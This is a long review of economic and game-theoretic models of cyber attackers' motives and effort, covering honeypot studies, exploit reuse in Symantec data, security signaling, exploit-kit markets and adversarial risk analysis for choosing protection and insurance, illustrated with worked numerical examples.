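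The model predicted that every visitor would attack, but in 66 of the 230 sessions the visitor logged in and did nothing. Schneider and colleagues suggest that these visitors may have suspected a decoy more strongly than the model assumes, though that leaves it unclear why they logged in. Or they may have just been curious whether the leaked password worked, and satisfied when it did. The second explanation fits the formula, since $S$ can be large and easily earned. But the formula has four kinds of reward, none of them measured, so it can be made to fit almost any behaviour after the fact.

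One visitor, probably a single person, came back to the second decoy over nine sessions. The visitor first tried to install cryptocurrency mining software and left when it would not run. Later the visitor tried to gain full control of the machine, then to erase everything on it, then to install a desktop and web browsers, and in one session to set up a firewall that would keep other people out. The visitor apparently came for money and turned to vandalism out of spite when the mining failed, a motive that the payoff formula does not include.

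A qualitative study can show that such a change happens, and therefore that a fixed payoff for each attacker may be too simple. It can't show how often it happens, because these sessions came only from people who read leaked passwords on public sites, some of whom came more than once. It also can't separate curiosity from prestige, because Schneider and colleagues saw only typed commands and questioned nobody. The unequal numbers and different launch dates (the equilibrium decoy started eleven weeks after the others) also weaken the comparison of session lengths.

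### Setting payoffs in 2025

Researchers still invent the attacker's numbers. Park and Dagher (2025), in *A Non-Zero-Sum Game Model for Optimal Cyber Defense Strategies*, study a defender who chooses which machine's connection to guard with a honeypot and an attacker who chooses which machine to attack. If the attacker picks machine $v$ and the honeypot is elsewhere, the attacker receives $V_v P - C$, where $V_v$ is the machine's value, $P$ is the chance that the attack works and $C$ is its cost. If the honeypot is there, the attacker loses $C$. The defender's loss is also valued at $V_v$, so only the cost is specific to the attacker.

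The sum of the two players' payoffs therefore varies only with the attacker's choice of attack, which makes the game strategically zero-sum despite the paper's title. Park and Dagher set the price of the honeypot at 7 in every cell of their payoff tables, so it lowers the defender's payoff without affecting where the honeypot should go.

Park and Dagher chose the success rates and costs of six kinds of attack themselves. They gave phishing, which tricks people with fake messages, a 70% chance of success and a cost of 3. Social engineering, which covers other ways of manipulating people, had an 80% chance and a cost of 4, and ransomware had a 30% chance and a cost of 8. They then assigned attacks to machines at random and solved the game 1,000 times for each network size. The attackers mostly used phishing and social engineering, favouring social engineering on valuable machines and phishing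 on less valuable ones.

These results follow from the inputs. On a machine worth $V$, phishing earns $0.7V - 3$ and social engineering earns $0.8V - 4$, so social engineering is better only when the machine is worth more than 10. Park and Dagher also report that the defender does better in larger networks, but they kept the total value of the machines at 50 in every network, so adding a machine made the others less valuable. The simulation therefore shows how the chosen numbers interact, and gives no independent evidence about which attacks real criminals prefer.

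### Whose guess?

The main objection to separate payoffs is that the defender has to make them up. Collins, Xu and Brown (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity*, reviewed 80 technical papers and concluded that most traditional models ignore the defender's uncertainty about who the adversary is, what it wants and what it can do. Computing an equilibrium requires the adversary's preferences and capabilities, which a defender rarely knows, and poor estimates of them produce poor answers. Collins and colleagues think this may help explain why, as far as they know, security teams hardly use game theory. Another survey, *Information Security Games* (2021), found that the literature "fails to portray the reality of attacker payoffs". It also found no game-theoretic case studies of prominent attacks, which might have helped.

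Collins and colleagues recommend building models on standard data such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates the severity of software flaws. This would give defenders better estimates of how easy an attack is and how much harm it could do, but it would not help much with motives, because a flaw's score is the same whoever exploits it.

*HackAttack* (2015) avoids payoffs on the grounds that they are very hard to validate. Two attackers compete for the same machines, and whoever holds the most at the end wins. But this rule still assumes that attackers want as many machines as possible, which would fit someone building a network of hijacked computers to send spam but not a spy who needs one particular file server.

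Modelers usually avoid guessing the attacker's payoffs by mirroring the defender's losses. *Optimizing Investments in Cyber Hygiene for Protecting Healthcare Users* (2020) uses a zero-sum game because a defender who is unsure of the attacker's type should consider the worst case. Fielder and colleagues took a similar approach for small firms. In *Blue versus Red*, Fultz and Grossklags set the attacker's gain equal to the defender's loss for simplicity, but say in a footnote that they would often expect the two to differ.

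Supporters of separate payoffs can reply that the mirrored payoff is also a guess, and that records of real attacks often contradict it. A wrong guess does no harm if the defender only wants a limit on the average loss, as when the plan for the damage-seeker was used against an infiltrator. But a defender who uses the same numbers to predict the next target, or to steer the attacker towards a harmless one, needs the guess about the attacker's values to be right.

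Rass, König and Schauer (2022), in *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats using Game-Theory*, add a practical argument against writing a separate game for each possible attacker: if one game is hard to specify, several will hardly be easier. As in Rass's 2017 method, they keep the whole range of losses that the experts suggest instead of a single figure. This addresses the difficulty of stating the defender's own losses, which affects both mirrored and separate payoffs. For example, Lye and Wing's figure of 99 minutes for a defaced website leaves out lost customers, and so does an attacker's payoff copied from it.

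*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) treats mirroring as a special case. It derives results for when the defender's loss is the same multiple of the attacker's gain for every attack, but its evaluation uses a general model in which payoffs vary by target.

A defender can measure repair time after the next incident, but can check an attacker's payoffs only against what attackers do. Some guesses about payoffs are easier to test than others. In the five-node network, with protection only on the three most valuable nodes, a damage-seeker who knows the defence will never attack the fourth and fifth, while an infiltrator will attack only those two. A few weeks of logs could distinguish them, unless the attacker has misread the defence. Schneider and colleagues' formula gives no such prediction until someone assigns numbers to curiosity and prestige.

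## Attackers who weigh effort against reward: a model and two million attack signatures

The role of effort in attackers' choices is easier to check against real attacks than the role of curiosity or prestige. A hacker who finds a kind of attack too much work will use it late, rarely or never, and security companies record when attacks arrive. Models based on effort describe a cost-benefit attacker, such as the earlier thief who had to pay for a tool.

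Firms commonly judge a security product by its return on investment, which compares the losses it prevents with its price. Cremonini and Martini, in *Evaluating information security investments from attackers perspective*, propose also using a *return on attack*, which measures how worthwhile an attack still is for the hacker. Two products that save the firm the same amount may differ greatly in how much trouble they cause a hacker, so a firm that uses both measures may choose a different product than it would using return on investment alone.

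Marco Cremonini then worked with Dmitri Nizovtsev, of Washburn University's business school, on attackers who can choose among several targets and switch between them. *Understanding and Influencing Attackers' Decisions* (Nizovtsev and Cremonini, 2006) compares attackers who know how well each target is protected with attackers who don't. When attackers know, a security measure has both a direct effect, making its owner's system harder to break into, and a behavioural effect, leading attackers to put more of their effort into weaker systems. Firms that overlook the behavioural effect spend too little on security or spend in the wrong place.

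### Two shops and a hundred hours

A small example with invented numbers separates the two effects. Two online shops, A and B, hold equally valuable data. A hacker who works on a shop for $x$ hours, up to 100, breaks in with probability

$$P = v\,\sqrt{x/100}$$

where $v$ is the shop's weakness. Because of the square root, the hacker has to work four times as long to double the chance of success. Both shops start with a weakness of 0.8, and an upgrade halves it to 0.4.

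A hacker with 100 hours should split them so that one more hour would add the same amount to the chance of success at either shop. After $x$ hours at a shop, one more adds $v/(20\sqrt{x})$, so the best split is in proportion to $v^2$. Two equally weak shops get 50 hours each. If A has upgraded and the hacker can tell, A gets 20 hours and B gets 80.

| Situation | Hours on A | Hours on B | Chance of a break-in at A | Chance of a break-in at B |
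|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shop has upgraded | 50 | 50 | 57% | 57% |
| A has upgraded, hacker can't tell | 50 | 50 | 28% | 57% |
| A has upgraded, hacker can tell and has 100 hours to fill | 20 | 80 | 18% | 72% |
| A has upgraded, hacker can tell and counts the cost of each hour | 12.5 | 50 | 14% | 57% |

The direct effect lowers A's risk from 57% to 28%, and the behavioural effect lowers it further to 18%. The upgrade therefore protects A more when the hacker can see it. *Attackers' Motivation and Security Investment* (Cremonini and Nizovtsev, 2007) derives this result in general for attackers who can tell targets apart.

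Suppose a break-in costs either shop $100,000 and the upgrade costs $35,000. If A considers only the direct effect, it expects to save $28,300 and turns the upgrade down. If it allows for the hacker's response, it expects to save $38,700 and buys. The Gordon–Loeb model, a standard way to set a security budget, also leaves out the attacker's choices. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) has the attacker optimise as well, and concludes that the Gordon–Loeb model leads to too little protection. In its successor, *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2023), the defender's best investment is always one of three types, and a small change in the firm's initial vulnerability can switch it to a very different type.

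The upgrade at A raises B's expected loss by about $15,000. If one company owned both shops, the upgrade would therefore save it only $23,700. If the upgrade cost $25,000, a company that overlooked the attacks diverted to B would buy it and lose money. When British banks replaced signatures with PINs for purchases in shops, fraud in shops fell, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in remote purchases rose sharply.

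B now has more reason to upgrade than A had, since upgrading would cut its risk from 72% to 28% and its expected loss by $43,300. If B upgrades too, the hacker goes back to spending 50 hours on each shop. Each shop has then paid $35,000 to reduce its expected loss by $28,300, so both would have been better off if neither had upgraded.

That unhappy result depends on the hacker having 100 hours to fill whatever the shops do. Another hacker might count the cost of each hour and work on a shop only until a further hour earns less than it costs. If a break-in is worth $R$ to this hacker and an hour costs $k$, the hacker spends

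$$x = \left(\frac{R\,v}{20\,k}\right)^2$$

hours on each shop. When a break-in is worth about 177 hours of work, this comes to 50 hours on a shop that hasn't upgraded and 12.5 on one that has. The hours saved at A don't go to B, because the hacker was already giving B as many as it was worth. A's upgrade now saves $42,400. If both shops upgrade, each ends up $7,400 better off after paying for it.

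### Showing strength and hiding weakness

Once A has upgraded, it wants the hacker to know. Against the hacker with 100 hours, making A's strength public lowers A's risk from 28% to 18% and raises B's from 57% to 72%, so B would rather the hacker couldn't tell the shops apart. Cremonini and Nizovtsev (2009) conclude in *Risks and Benefits of Signaling Information System Characteristics to Strategic Attackers* that well-protected targets can deter attackers by signaling their strength, because attackers motivated by money tend to choose less protected targets.

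Hiding works only while the hacker has no other clue. If strong shops regularly prove their strength, a hacker can take silence as a sign of weakness. A hacker who knows that only one of the two shops has upgraded can also tell from A's announcement that B hasn't. The proof has to be hard to fake. B can copy a badge that reads "secure" for free, but it can't get a certificate from an auditor who fails weak shops. A also has to show that its defences are strong without revealing how they work.

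It is less clear whether defenders gain as a group. *Role of Signaling in Information Warfare* (Nizovtsev and Cremonini, 2007) found that being able to signal makes defenders better off overall. The 2009 article makes a more cautious claim, that signaling may do so under certain conditions. In the two-shop example, the information alone helps only the hacker, who can expect 0.89 break-ins across the two shops when A's upgrade is visible and 0.85 when it is hidden. The shops can gain only through what they buy in response.

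If nobody could see an upgrade, neither shop would pay $35,000 for one. If hackers can see it, both shops buy. This leaves them $7,400 better off against the hacker who weighs the effort of each hour, but $6,700 worse off against the one with 100 hours to fill. So in this example, visible security helps the shops as a group only if it leads hackers to work less overall instead of moving their effort to the other shop.

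### Why a mass attacker keeps an old exploit

Security advice has often assumed an attacker with no such limits. The assumption comes from cryptography, where Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao proposed in 1983 that a protocol should withstand anything a saboteur might do. For a company's software, it implies that somebody will eventually attack every *vulnerability*, or flaw, and that the company should fix every severe one. Yet attackers on the web were using only about 100 of the some 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases.

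Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, explain this by the effort of writing an *exploit*, a program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Their *work-averse* attacker won't adopt a new exploit while the old one still gives satisfactory results. They apply the idea to *mass attackers*, who want to infect as many machines as possible and don't care whose. Most get their exploits from a common pool, often by renting an *exploit kit*, a package of ready-made attacks.

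The simplest version comes from an earlier paper by Allodi and Massacci, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*. The expected profit from an exploit for vulnerability $v$ at time $t$ is

$$E[U_{t,v}] = n(t,v)\, r(I(v)) - c(v)$$

Here $n$ is the number of machines the exploit can still reach, and $r$ is the revenue from each machine. This revenue rises with the vulnerability's impact $I$, which is how much control it gives the attacker. The cost $c$ covers writing or buying the exploit and delivering the attack. As people update their software, $n$ shrinks towards zero. The attacker switches to a new exploit when its profit would exceed what the attacker can still earn from the old one.

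Suppose an attacker has an exploit that works on 400,000 machines and earns an average of 10 cents from each one infected in a campaign. The same machines have an unfixed flaw in another program, but an exploit for it is worth nothing at first, because the attacker can already reach every machine. Once 90% of the owners have fixed the first flaw, the second exploit would reach 360,000 machines that the first no longer can, worth $36,000 in the next campaign. If the second exploit costs $36,000 to write, the attacker waits until then. Allodi and colleagues cite evidence that fixing 90% of vulnerable systems can take more than six months.

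If both flaws are in the same version of the same program and one update removes both, any machine that is safe from the old exploit is also safe from the new one. The new exploit then reaches no additional machines, so it isn't worth writing. This leads to the model's most distinctive prediction, that mass attackers will use only one exploit for each version of a program.

The 2021 paper extends the idea to an attacker who plans ahead. Of $N$ machines, a fraction $\theta_V$ has the vulnerabilities $V$ that the attacker already exploits, and people fix them at a rate $\lambda$, so that $N\theta_V e^{-\lambda t}$ machines remain open at time $t$. Adding a vulnerability $v$ has a fixed cost $C$ and raises the fraction to $\theta_{V\cup v}$. The attacker discounts future income at a rate $\delta$. Allodi and colleagues neglect the cost of maintaining an exploit, since attackers can disguise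 old code automatically in minutes. They give the time of the next update as

$$T^{*} = \frac{1}{\delta}\,\log\!\left[\frac{C}{r} - \frac{\delta}{\lambda+\delta}\,(\theta_{V\cup v}-\theta_V)\,N\right]$$

A costlier exploit therefore arrives later, and one that opens up many new machines arrives sooner.

The formula doesn't quite follow from maximising profit. In the objective that Allodi and colleagues write down, the old exploit earns the same whether or not the attacker adds a new one, so its revenue cancels. If the new exploit is the last one added, the part of the profit that depends on its timing is

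$$e^{-\delta T}\left[\frac{rN(\theta_{V\cup v}-\theta_V)}{\lambda+\delta} - C\right]$$

The attacker should add the exploit at once if the bracket is positive and never if it is negative. The finite date comes from an extra condition in their proposition, under which the attacker stops waiting when the gain from further delay has fallen to the revenue from one machine. Solving that condition gives $\delta C/r$, where the published formula has $C/r$. Their revenue function also leaves out machines that have fixed the old flaw but not the new one, which are the reason for waiting in the example with 400,000 machines. The data are therefore a better test of the broader idea that new exploits are expensive than of this particular date.

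### What Symantec's records show

An *attack signature* is a pattern that security software uses to recognise a particular attack. The security company Symantec collected detections from more than a million machines whose users had agreed to share them, and Allodi and colleagues followed each machine for up to three years. The "two million attack signatures" in their title are 2,324,500 rows of data. Each row represents a pair of attacks, a certain number of days apart, on one or more machines of the same type in the same country. For example, one row covers 186 machines in Italy on which an attack on one vulnerability followed an attack on another after 83 days. The data contain only 1,573 distinct signatures, and the researchers dropped 112 of those because each matched more than one vulnerability.

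In every kind of software studied, the most common pair was an attack on a vulnerability followed by another attack on the same one. The prediction of one exploit per version fit plug-ins such as Flash Player well. When attackers moved to a new vulnerability in a plug-in, they more often chose one in a different version of the program than one in the same version. For server software, the two choices were about equally common.

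Internet Explorer was an exception to the predicted order, because attackers used two different vulnerabilities in version 7. Allodi and colleagues traced the exception to a single pair of flaws, made public 98 days apart. The published exploit for one was essentially the exploit for the other, rearranged and with some variables renamed. Without that pair, the results followed the predicted order. Although removing an inconvenient case after seeing the results is usually a bad sign, this exception fits the theory well, because a work-averse attacker would use a second exploit that takes almost no extra work.

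Attackers also kept using old exploits for a long time. A machine became more likely to face an attack on a new vulnerability than a repeat of the old attack only after about 800 days. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit. *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, an earlier version of the study by Allodi, Massacci and Williams, estimated that a complete change of exploits takes three to four years. These figures support the model but don't test it severely, because it predicted only that the delay would exceed about 100 days.

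The researchers then estimated how many machines each pair of attacks reached, allowing for the country, the type of user and how often the user was attacked. The following percentages come from their estimates.

| Feature of the pair of attacks | Model's prediction | Estimated change in machines attacked |
|---|---|---|
| One more year between the attacks | Fewer machines | −9% |
| The later vulnerability is easy to exploit | Fewer machines | −37% |
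| The later vulnerability has a high impact | More machines | +27% |
| The later vulnerability has a higher impact than the earlier one | Fewer machines | −19% |

In the model, attackers can justify the effort of exploiting an easy vulnerability by infecting fewer machines, so they will exploit it even when few machines have it.

All four estimates have the predicted sign when the calculation controls for country and user. In one version without those controls, the effect of a higher impact than before is slightly positive instead of negative. All the estimates are statistically significant, but with 2.3 million rows almost any estimate would be. The rows also aren't independent, since Allodi and Massacci counted only 120 vulnerabilities in the data they drew from the same Symantec collection. The full calculation explains about 13% of the variation in the number of machines attacked, but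 the delay and the features of the vulnerabilities alone explain less than 2%. Effort seems to influence attackers' choice of exploits more clearly than the number of machines they hit.

Because attackers reuse old exploits, a defender may have a cheaper option than updating everything. A firm can install a filter that recognises the one exploit in wide use against a program and put off fixing the program's other flaws. This suits industrial control systems, which operators often cannot update at all. Allodi and colleagues also recommend varying the software that machines run. If half of the 400,000 machines in the earlier example ran a different program, a new exploit could earn at most $20,000, so it would not be worth spending $36,000 to write it.

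The filter makes sense for one firm, but it would work less well if every firm used it. Attackers keep using the old exploit because so many machines remain vulnerable to it. If every firm filtered it out, the exploit would earn them nothing, and they would have a reason to pay for a new one aimed at a flaw the firms had left alone.

### What a signature leaves out

Symantec's software can record only attacks that it recognises, on machines whose owners use it, so its data probably doesn't include an attack aimed at one company through a flaw nobody else knows about. Allodi and Massacci deliberately leave out such dedicated attackers, because their motives and targets are hard to predict and there is little data on them. The groups that broke into Binance and the Littleton utility belong in that category, so a company with a determined enemy can take no comfort from mass attackers' reuse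 of old exploits. Some criminals do update their exploits quickly, including those who attack chip-and-PIN cards, who keep only a small stock.

A signature doesn't identify the attacker, so Allodi and colleagues can't tell whether an old exploit persists because one gang keeps using it or because newcomers keep picking it up. They also consider explanations other than work aversion. Only a few people may have the skill to write reliable exploits, and those people may be busy. Criminals may also struggle to find suppliers for all the parts of an attack. Allodi and colleagues doubt that skill is the bottleneck, since many sellers compete in underground markets, but they have no direct data on how long an exploit takes to write or what it costs. They instead use a standard rating of how complicated the vulnerability is to exploit.

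Revenue is also missing, so the researchers substitute the impact rating, assuming that more control over a machine is worth more money. They note an exception. Some hackers sell attacks that knock online gamers off their connections, and these hackers may earn the most from vulnerabilities that only make a system unavailable, which usually get low ratings.

### When writing exploits pays

The fixed cost $C$ depends on other people's choices, because most mass attackers use exploits that someone else chose to write. Shim, Allodi and Massacci model that choice in *Crime Pays If You Are Just an Average Hacker*. They watched black markets for more than six months and found that an exploit kit rented for between $1,500 and $2,500 a year. Some kits went on sale with exploits for vulnerabilities more than five years old, which is consistent with attackers being slow to replace old exploits.

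In their game a hacker divides time between honest work, such as selling vulnerabilities to software companies, and writing kits for criminals. Honest work brings a high income $B$ with probability $p$ and a low income $S$ otherwise, so its expected value is

$$pB + (1-p)S$$

A kit earns $Z$ if defenders don't detect it. With probability $q$ they do, after a fraction $t$ of its working life, and the hacker then earns only that fraction and suffers a cost $C_h$, which covers a damaged reputation and any legal penalty. The expected value of crime is

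$$q\,(Z\,t - C_h) + (1-q)\,Z$$

Shim and colleagues set $p$ at 0.5, $S$ at 0.3, $q$ at 0.1, $t$ at 0.9 and $C_h$ at 0.2. They based these values partly on an earlier study of smugglers and partly on what they had seen in the markets. For a hacker who values success in honest work at 1 and a successful kit at 0.8, honest work is worth 0.65 and crime 0.77. They then changed one number at a time to see when honest work would become the better choice.

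| Quantity changed | Starting value | Honest work pays more when it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the high honest income | 0.5 | About 0.67 |
| Low honest income | 0.3 | About 0.54 |
| Chance that defenders detect the kit | 0.1 | About 0.54 |
| Earnings from the kit | 0.8 | About 0.68 (a fall) |
| Cost to the hacker of detection | 0.2 | No value up to 1 |
| Fraction of the kit's life before detection | 0.9 | No value, even 0 |

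Harsher punishment fails because defenders detect only one kit in ten, so raising the penalty for being detected from 0.2 to 1 lowers the value of crime by just 0.08. Detecting more kits would work, but the detection rate would have to rise more than fivefold. Shim and colleagues therefore suggest combining measures. By their formula, if defenders detected three kits in ten, the low honest income would need to rise only to about 0.43.

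The paper's title refers to $p$. A highly skilled hacker is likely to get the high honest income and so stays honest, while an average one does better from crime. This result assumes that skill raises only the honest income. If a highly skilled hacker could also write a kit that sold for twice as much, the conclusion could easily reverse.

Shim and colleagues' formulas allow for pride, guilt and the pleasure of dominance as well as money. They consider a second kind of hacker, who values a successful kit at 1 and the best honest outcome at 0.8. Of the measures in the table, only cutting the earnings from the kit would change this hacker's choice, and those earnings would have to fall below about 0.58. A policy that turns one hacker honest can therefore have no effect on another who faces the same risks but values the outcomes differently.

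### AI and the fixed cost of an exploit

Allodi and colleagues' records date from before AI programs could write exploits. Such programs mainly change $C$. In the example with 400,000 machines, the attacker waited until 90% of owners had fixed the old flaw because a new exploit cost $36,000. If an AI program cut that cost to $4,000, the new exploit would be profitable once 10% had fixed it. If a constant share of the remaining owners fix the flaw each day, and 90% have done so after six months, the wait shrinks from six months to about eight days. Allodi and colleagues note that at zero cost their model again describes the all-powerful attacker, who may use any vulnerability at any time. The copied exploit for Internet Explorer 7 is a small example of this effect, since attackers used both flaws when the second exploit was nearly free.

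The cost that matters to an attacker is that of a working exploit, which depends on both the price of each attempt and the success rate. If an AI agent costs $50 per attempt and succeeds one time in 20, a working exploit costs $1,000 on average, plus whatever the attacker spends finding out which attempt succeeded.

Cheaper exploits don't by themselves raise $r$, the revenue from each machine. A ransomware gang still has to persuade the victim to pay, and a thief still has to launder the money. AI may also help defenders fix flaws sooner, which would raise $\lambda$. Old exploits would then lose their value faster, but so would new ones, so each would have less time to earn back its cost.

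If AI halves $k$, the cost of an hour's work in the two-shop example, the hacker who counts the cost of each hour spends four times as long on an upgraded shop, and the chance of a break-in there doubles from 14% to 28%. Filtering only the exploit in wide use also becomes riskier, because it relies on a second exploit being too expensive for attackers.

### When the reward isn't money

The cost-benefit attacker counts only their own costs, unlike the attacker in the small firm's zero-sum game. But the model still needs a reward to weigh against those costs, and Cremonini and Nizovtsev's result about deterrence assumes that the reward is financial. Allodi and colleagues also allow revenue to be praise on a hacker forum, but their records can't show which reward an attacker sought, because a vandal who dislikes work would reuse old exploits just as a thief would.

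The difference matters when a firm decides whether to advertise its defences. Suppose the hacker who counts the cost of each hour wants to impress other hackers, and breaking into the upgraded shop earns twice as much admiration as breaking into the other. Doubling $R$ for shop A offsets the halving of $v$, so the hacker spends 50 hours there, as many as before the upgrade. A's risk is 28% instead of 14%. If the admiration is worth more than twice as much, the upgrade draws extra attacks, and A would have been better off not advertising it.

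A shop whose attackers only want card numbers can therefore publish its audit results with some confidence, but a security company that attackers would like to breach for the prestige has less reason to do so.

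## Putting probabilities on the attacker's motives: a firm choosing protection and insurance

A firm deciding whether to advertise its defences seldom knows if its next attacker will want card numbers or prestige. If it lists several attacker types and gives each a probability, it is playing a *Bayesian game*, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced in 1967.

### A thief or a saboteur

The firm from the earlier example has one analyst, a customer database and a public website. It now thinks there is a 70% chance that its attacker is a profit-seeker, who would sell the customer records, and a 30% chance that the attacker is a saboteur, who wants to stop the firm from trading. As before, an attack fails if it hits whichever target the analyst is watching.

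| Unwatched target | Firm's loss | Profit-seeker's gain | Saboteur's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Website | 3 | 1 | 6 |

The analyst watches the database with probability $c$, and the attacker can see this. The profit-seeker prefers the database as long as $5(1-c)$ is at least $c$, which holds up to a coverage of 5/6. The saboteur prefers it only up to 1/4. Between those two points the profit-seeker hits the database and the saboteur the website, so the firm's average loss is

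$$0.7 \times 6(1-c) + 0.3 \times 3c = 4.2 - 3.3c$$

The expected loss falls as $c$ rises and reaches 1.45 at 5/6. Above 5/6, both attackers choose the website and the firm loses at least 2.5. Below 1/4, both choose the database and the firm loses at least 4.5. The best coverage is therefore 5/6, the same as if the firm were sure of facing the profit-seeker. The possibility of a saboteur raises the expected loss from 1 to 1.45 but doesn't change how the firm should assign the analyst. The best coverage would drop to 1/4 only if the saboteur were more than two-thirds likely.

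Averaging the two attackers into one, who gains 4.1 from the database and 2.5 from the website, raises the firm's expected loss to 2.15, because planning for that attacker puts the analyst on the database 62% of the time. The averaged payoffs would suit a single attacker with mixed motives, as some members of Lapsus$ may have had, but neither attacker on the firm's list has those payoffs.

The 5/6 plan leaves the profit-seeker almost indifferent between the database and the website, so if the website is worth slightly more than 1 to him, he switches to it and the firm loses 2.5 instead of 1. Suppose the firm thinks his value for the website is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. Under the 5/6 plan, he attacks the website half the time, and the firm's expected loss is 1.98. The best coverage is 77%, which keeps him on the database even if the website is worth 1.5 to him and lowers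 the expected loss to 1.66.

### Forecasting the attack

Adversarial risk analysis adds realistic detail by having the defender put probability distributions on everything it doesn't know about the attacker, rather than list a few attacker types. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to a firm choosing security measures and insurance together.

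The method begins with the firm's own decision. For each package $d$ of controls and insurance and each attack $a$, the firm works out its expected utility $\psi_D(d,a)$, which reflects its costs and its attitude to risk. If $p(a \mid d)$ is the probability of each attack when the firm has bought package $d$, the best package is

$$d^* = \arg\max_d \sum_a p(a \mid d)\,\psi_D(d,a)$$

The difficulty is $p(a \mid d)$, because the attacker responds to the package.

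The firm estimates $p(a \mid d)$ by simulating the attacker's choice. For any package, the attacker will choose the attack with the highest expected utility, given his payoffs and his beliefs about what each attack would achieve. The firm knows neither, so it describes both with probability distributions. A computer draws one set of payoffs and beliefs from these distributions, then finds and records the attack that the attacker would choose. After thousands of draws, the share in which he chooses attack $a$ is the estimate of $p(a \mid d)$. In the two-target example with a coverage of 5/6, half the simulated profit-seekers and all the simulated saboteurs choose the website, so its attack probability is 65%.

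The computer repeats this for every package, and the firm compares the results.

### A firm with 90 computers and one rival

The case study uses data from a Spanish company with 60 staff and 90 computers, simplified and masked for confidentiality. The company's premises are worth €5 million, its computers €200,000, and its half of the market €1.5 million in profit over the coming year. It faces threats from fire, computer viruses and a rival company that might flood its online services with traffic from hijacked computers. The model treats fires and viruses as random events, so the rival is the only adversary.

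| Control | Cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-fire system | €1,500 | Cuts the average fire from about 78 minutes to 25; two hours would destroy everything |
| Firewall | €2,250 | Cuts a computer's monthly chance of infection from 33% to 0.5% |
| Safety procedures | €2,000 | Halve the chance of infection |
| Flood protection | €2,400 to €12,000 | Absorbs 2, 5, 10 or 1,000 gigabits of traffic per second |

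These controls make 40 combinations, and the firm can add traditional, cyber or comprehensive insurance to any of them, or none.

The rival chooses how many attacks to launch, from 0 to 30. An attack lasts about four hours and carries about 5 gigabits per second, and it works only if the traffic exceeds what the firm's protection absorbs. While its services are down, the firm loses customers fast enough to lose its whole market share in five to eight days, and they all go to the rival, its only competitor. He pays €792 per attack and has a 0.2% chance each time of being caught, which would cost him about €2.4 million, mostly because regulators would suspend his business. He is modeled as risk-seeking. Rios Insua and colleagues put probability distributions on the length and strength of the attacks, the rate of customer loss, the chance and cost of detection, and how risk-seeking the rival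 is.

On average figures, an attack on the unprotected firm earns the rival about €40,600 and costs him about €5,700, including the risk of being caught. The simulation drew 20,000 rivals for each level of protection. Every rival attacked an unprotected firm at least 18 times, most often 29 or 30. Protection of 1,000 gigabits deterred all of them. With 10 gigabits they all still attacked, though the number of attacks varied widely and averaged 21.

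That last result depends on an assumption about the attacker's character. Only about 3% of attacks would get through 10 gigabits of protection, so the average attack would earn about €1,200, far less than it costs. A rival who cared only about expected profit would leave the firm alone, but the simulated one keeps attacking, presumably because his taste for risk makes him give little weight to the small chance of ruin.

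The best package consists of the anti-fire system, the firewall, 1,000 gigabits of flood protection and comprehensive insurance. Its expected utility is 0.9954, against 0.8242 for buying nothing. Under the firm's utility function, the package is equivalent to a sure loss of about €20,000, and buying nothing to a sure loss of about €825,000. The second-best package has the same controls but traditional insurance, and is worse by the equivalent of less than €2,000.

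The insurance has little to do with the rival, because none of the policies pays for lost customers. It is worth buying mainly because of fire. With the anti-fire system installed, average payouts under the model's inputs are about €18,000 a year, for a premium of a few hundred euros. Rios Insua and colleagues describe the firm as averse to risk, but their formula makes it risk-seeking. It would rather toss a coin between losing nothing and losing €7 million than lose €3 million for certain. A cautious firm would have even more reason to insure. The model also leaves out any effect of insurance on the attacker's payoff. This may matter for extortion, since there is evidence that ransomware gangs look for a victim's policy before setting the ransom.

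Rios Insua and colleagues also varied the chance of fire and the budget. Their recommendation holds unless the yearly chance of fire is below about 0.9%, rather than the 2.2% they assume, in which case the anti-fire system is no longer worth buying. With a budget of €8,000, the firm should buy the firewall, 10 gigabits of flood protection and comprehensive insurance, for €7,650. They report no similar check on their assumptions about the rival. If he didn't enjoy risk, the 10-gigabit protection would be enough to deter him and the firm could save €7,200, which is more than it spends on all its other controls and insurance.

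### What the two sides need not know about each other

In Harsanyi's Bayesian games the players share a *common prior*, meaning that both sides hold the same probabilities over the types and each knows that the other does. The firm's 70% would have to be common knowledge between it and its attackers. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, consider this unrealistic in security, where opponents hide what they know. Game theorists have devised Bayesian games without a common prior, but according to *Insider threat modeling* (2019) these "have not caught on". Adversarial risk analysis avoids the assumption by advising only one side. It uses the firm's beliefs about the attacker, whether or not the attacker shares them.

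If the attacker sees the defence before choosing, the two approaches give the same answer, because neither the thief's choice nor the saboteur's depends on whether the firm puts the chance of facing the saboteur at 30% or 3%. Banks and colleagues show that each simulated attacker then corresponds to a type, and the distribution the computer draws them from corresponds to the prior. Adversarial risk analysis is useful here as a practical way to decide which types to include and how likely each one is.

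The two methods can give different answers when the attacker can't see the defence, because he then has to guess it. In the Bayesian game, he works it out from the payoffs and probabilities that both sides know. The equilibrium coverage in the two-target example is again 5/6, and the firm loses 2 on average. In adversarial risk analysis, the firm instead puts probabilities on the attacker's guess. Suppose the firm is sure that either attacker would expect the analyst to split the nights evenly. The thief would then go for the database and the saboteur for the website, whatever the analyst did. The firm should therefore watch the database every night, for an expected loss of 0.9. But if the thief finds out, he will go for the website, and the firm will lose 3 whichever attacker it faces.

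Forecasting the attacker's guess can lead to an endless regress, because his guess depends on what he thinks the firm thinks of him. Banks and colleagues would stop where the defender has no more information and use a deliberately vague probability distribution there.

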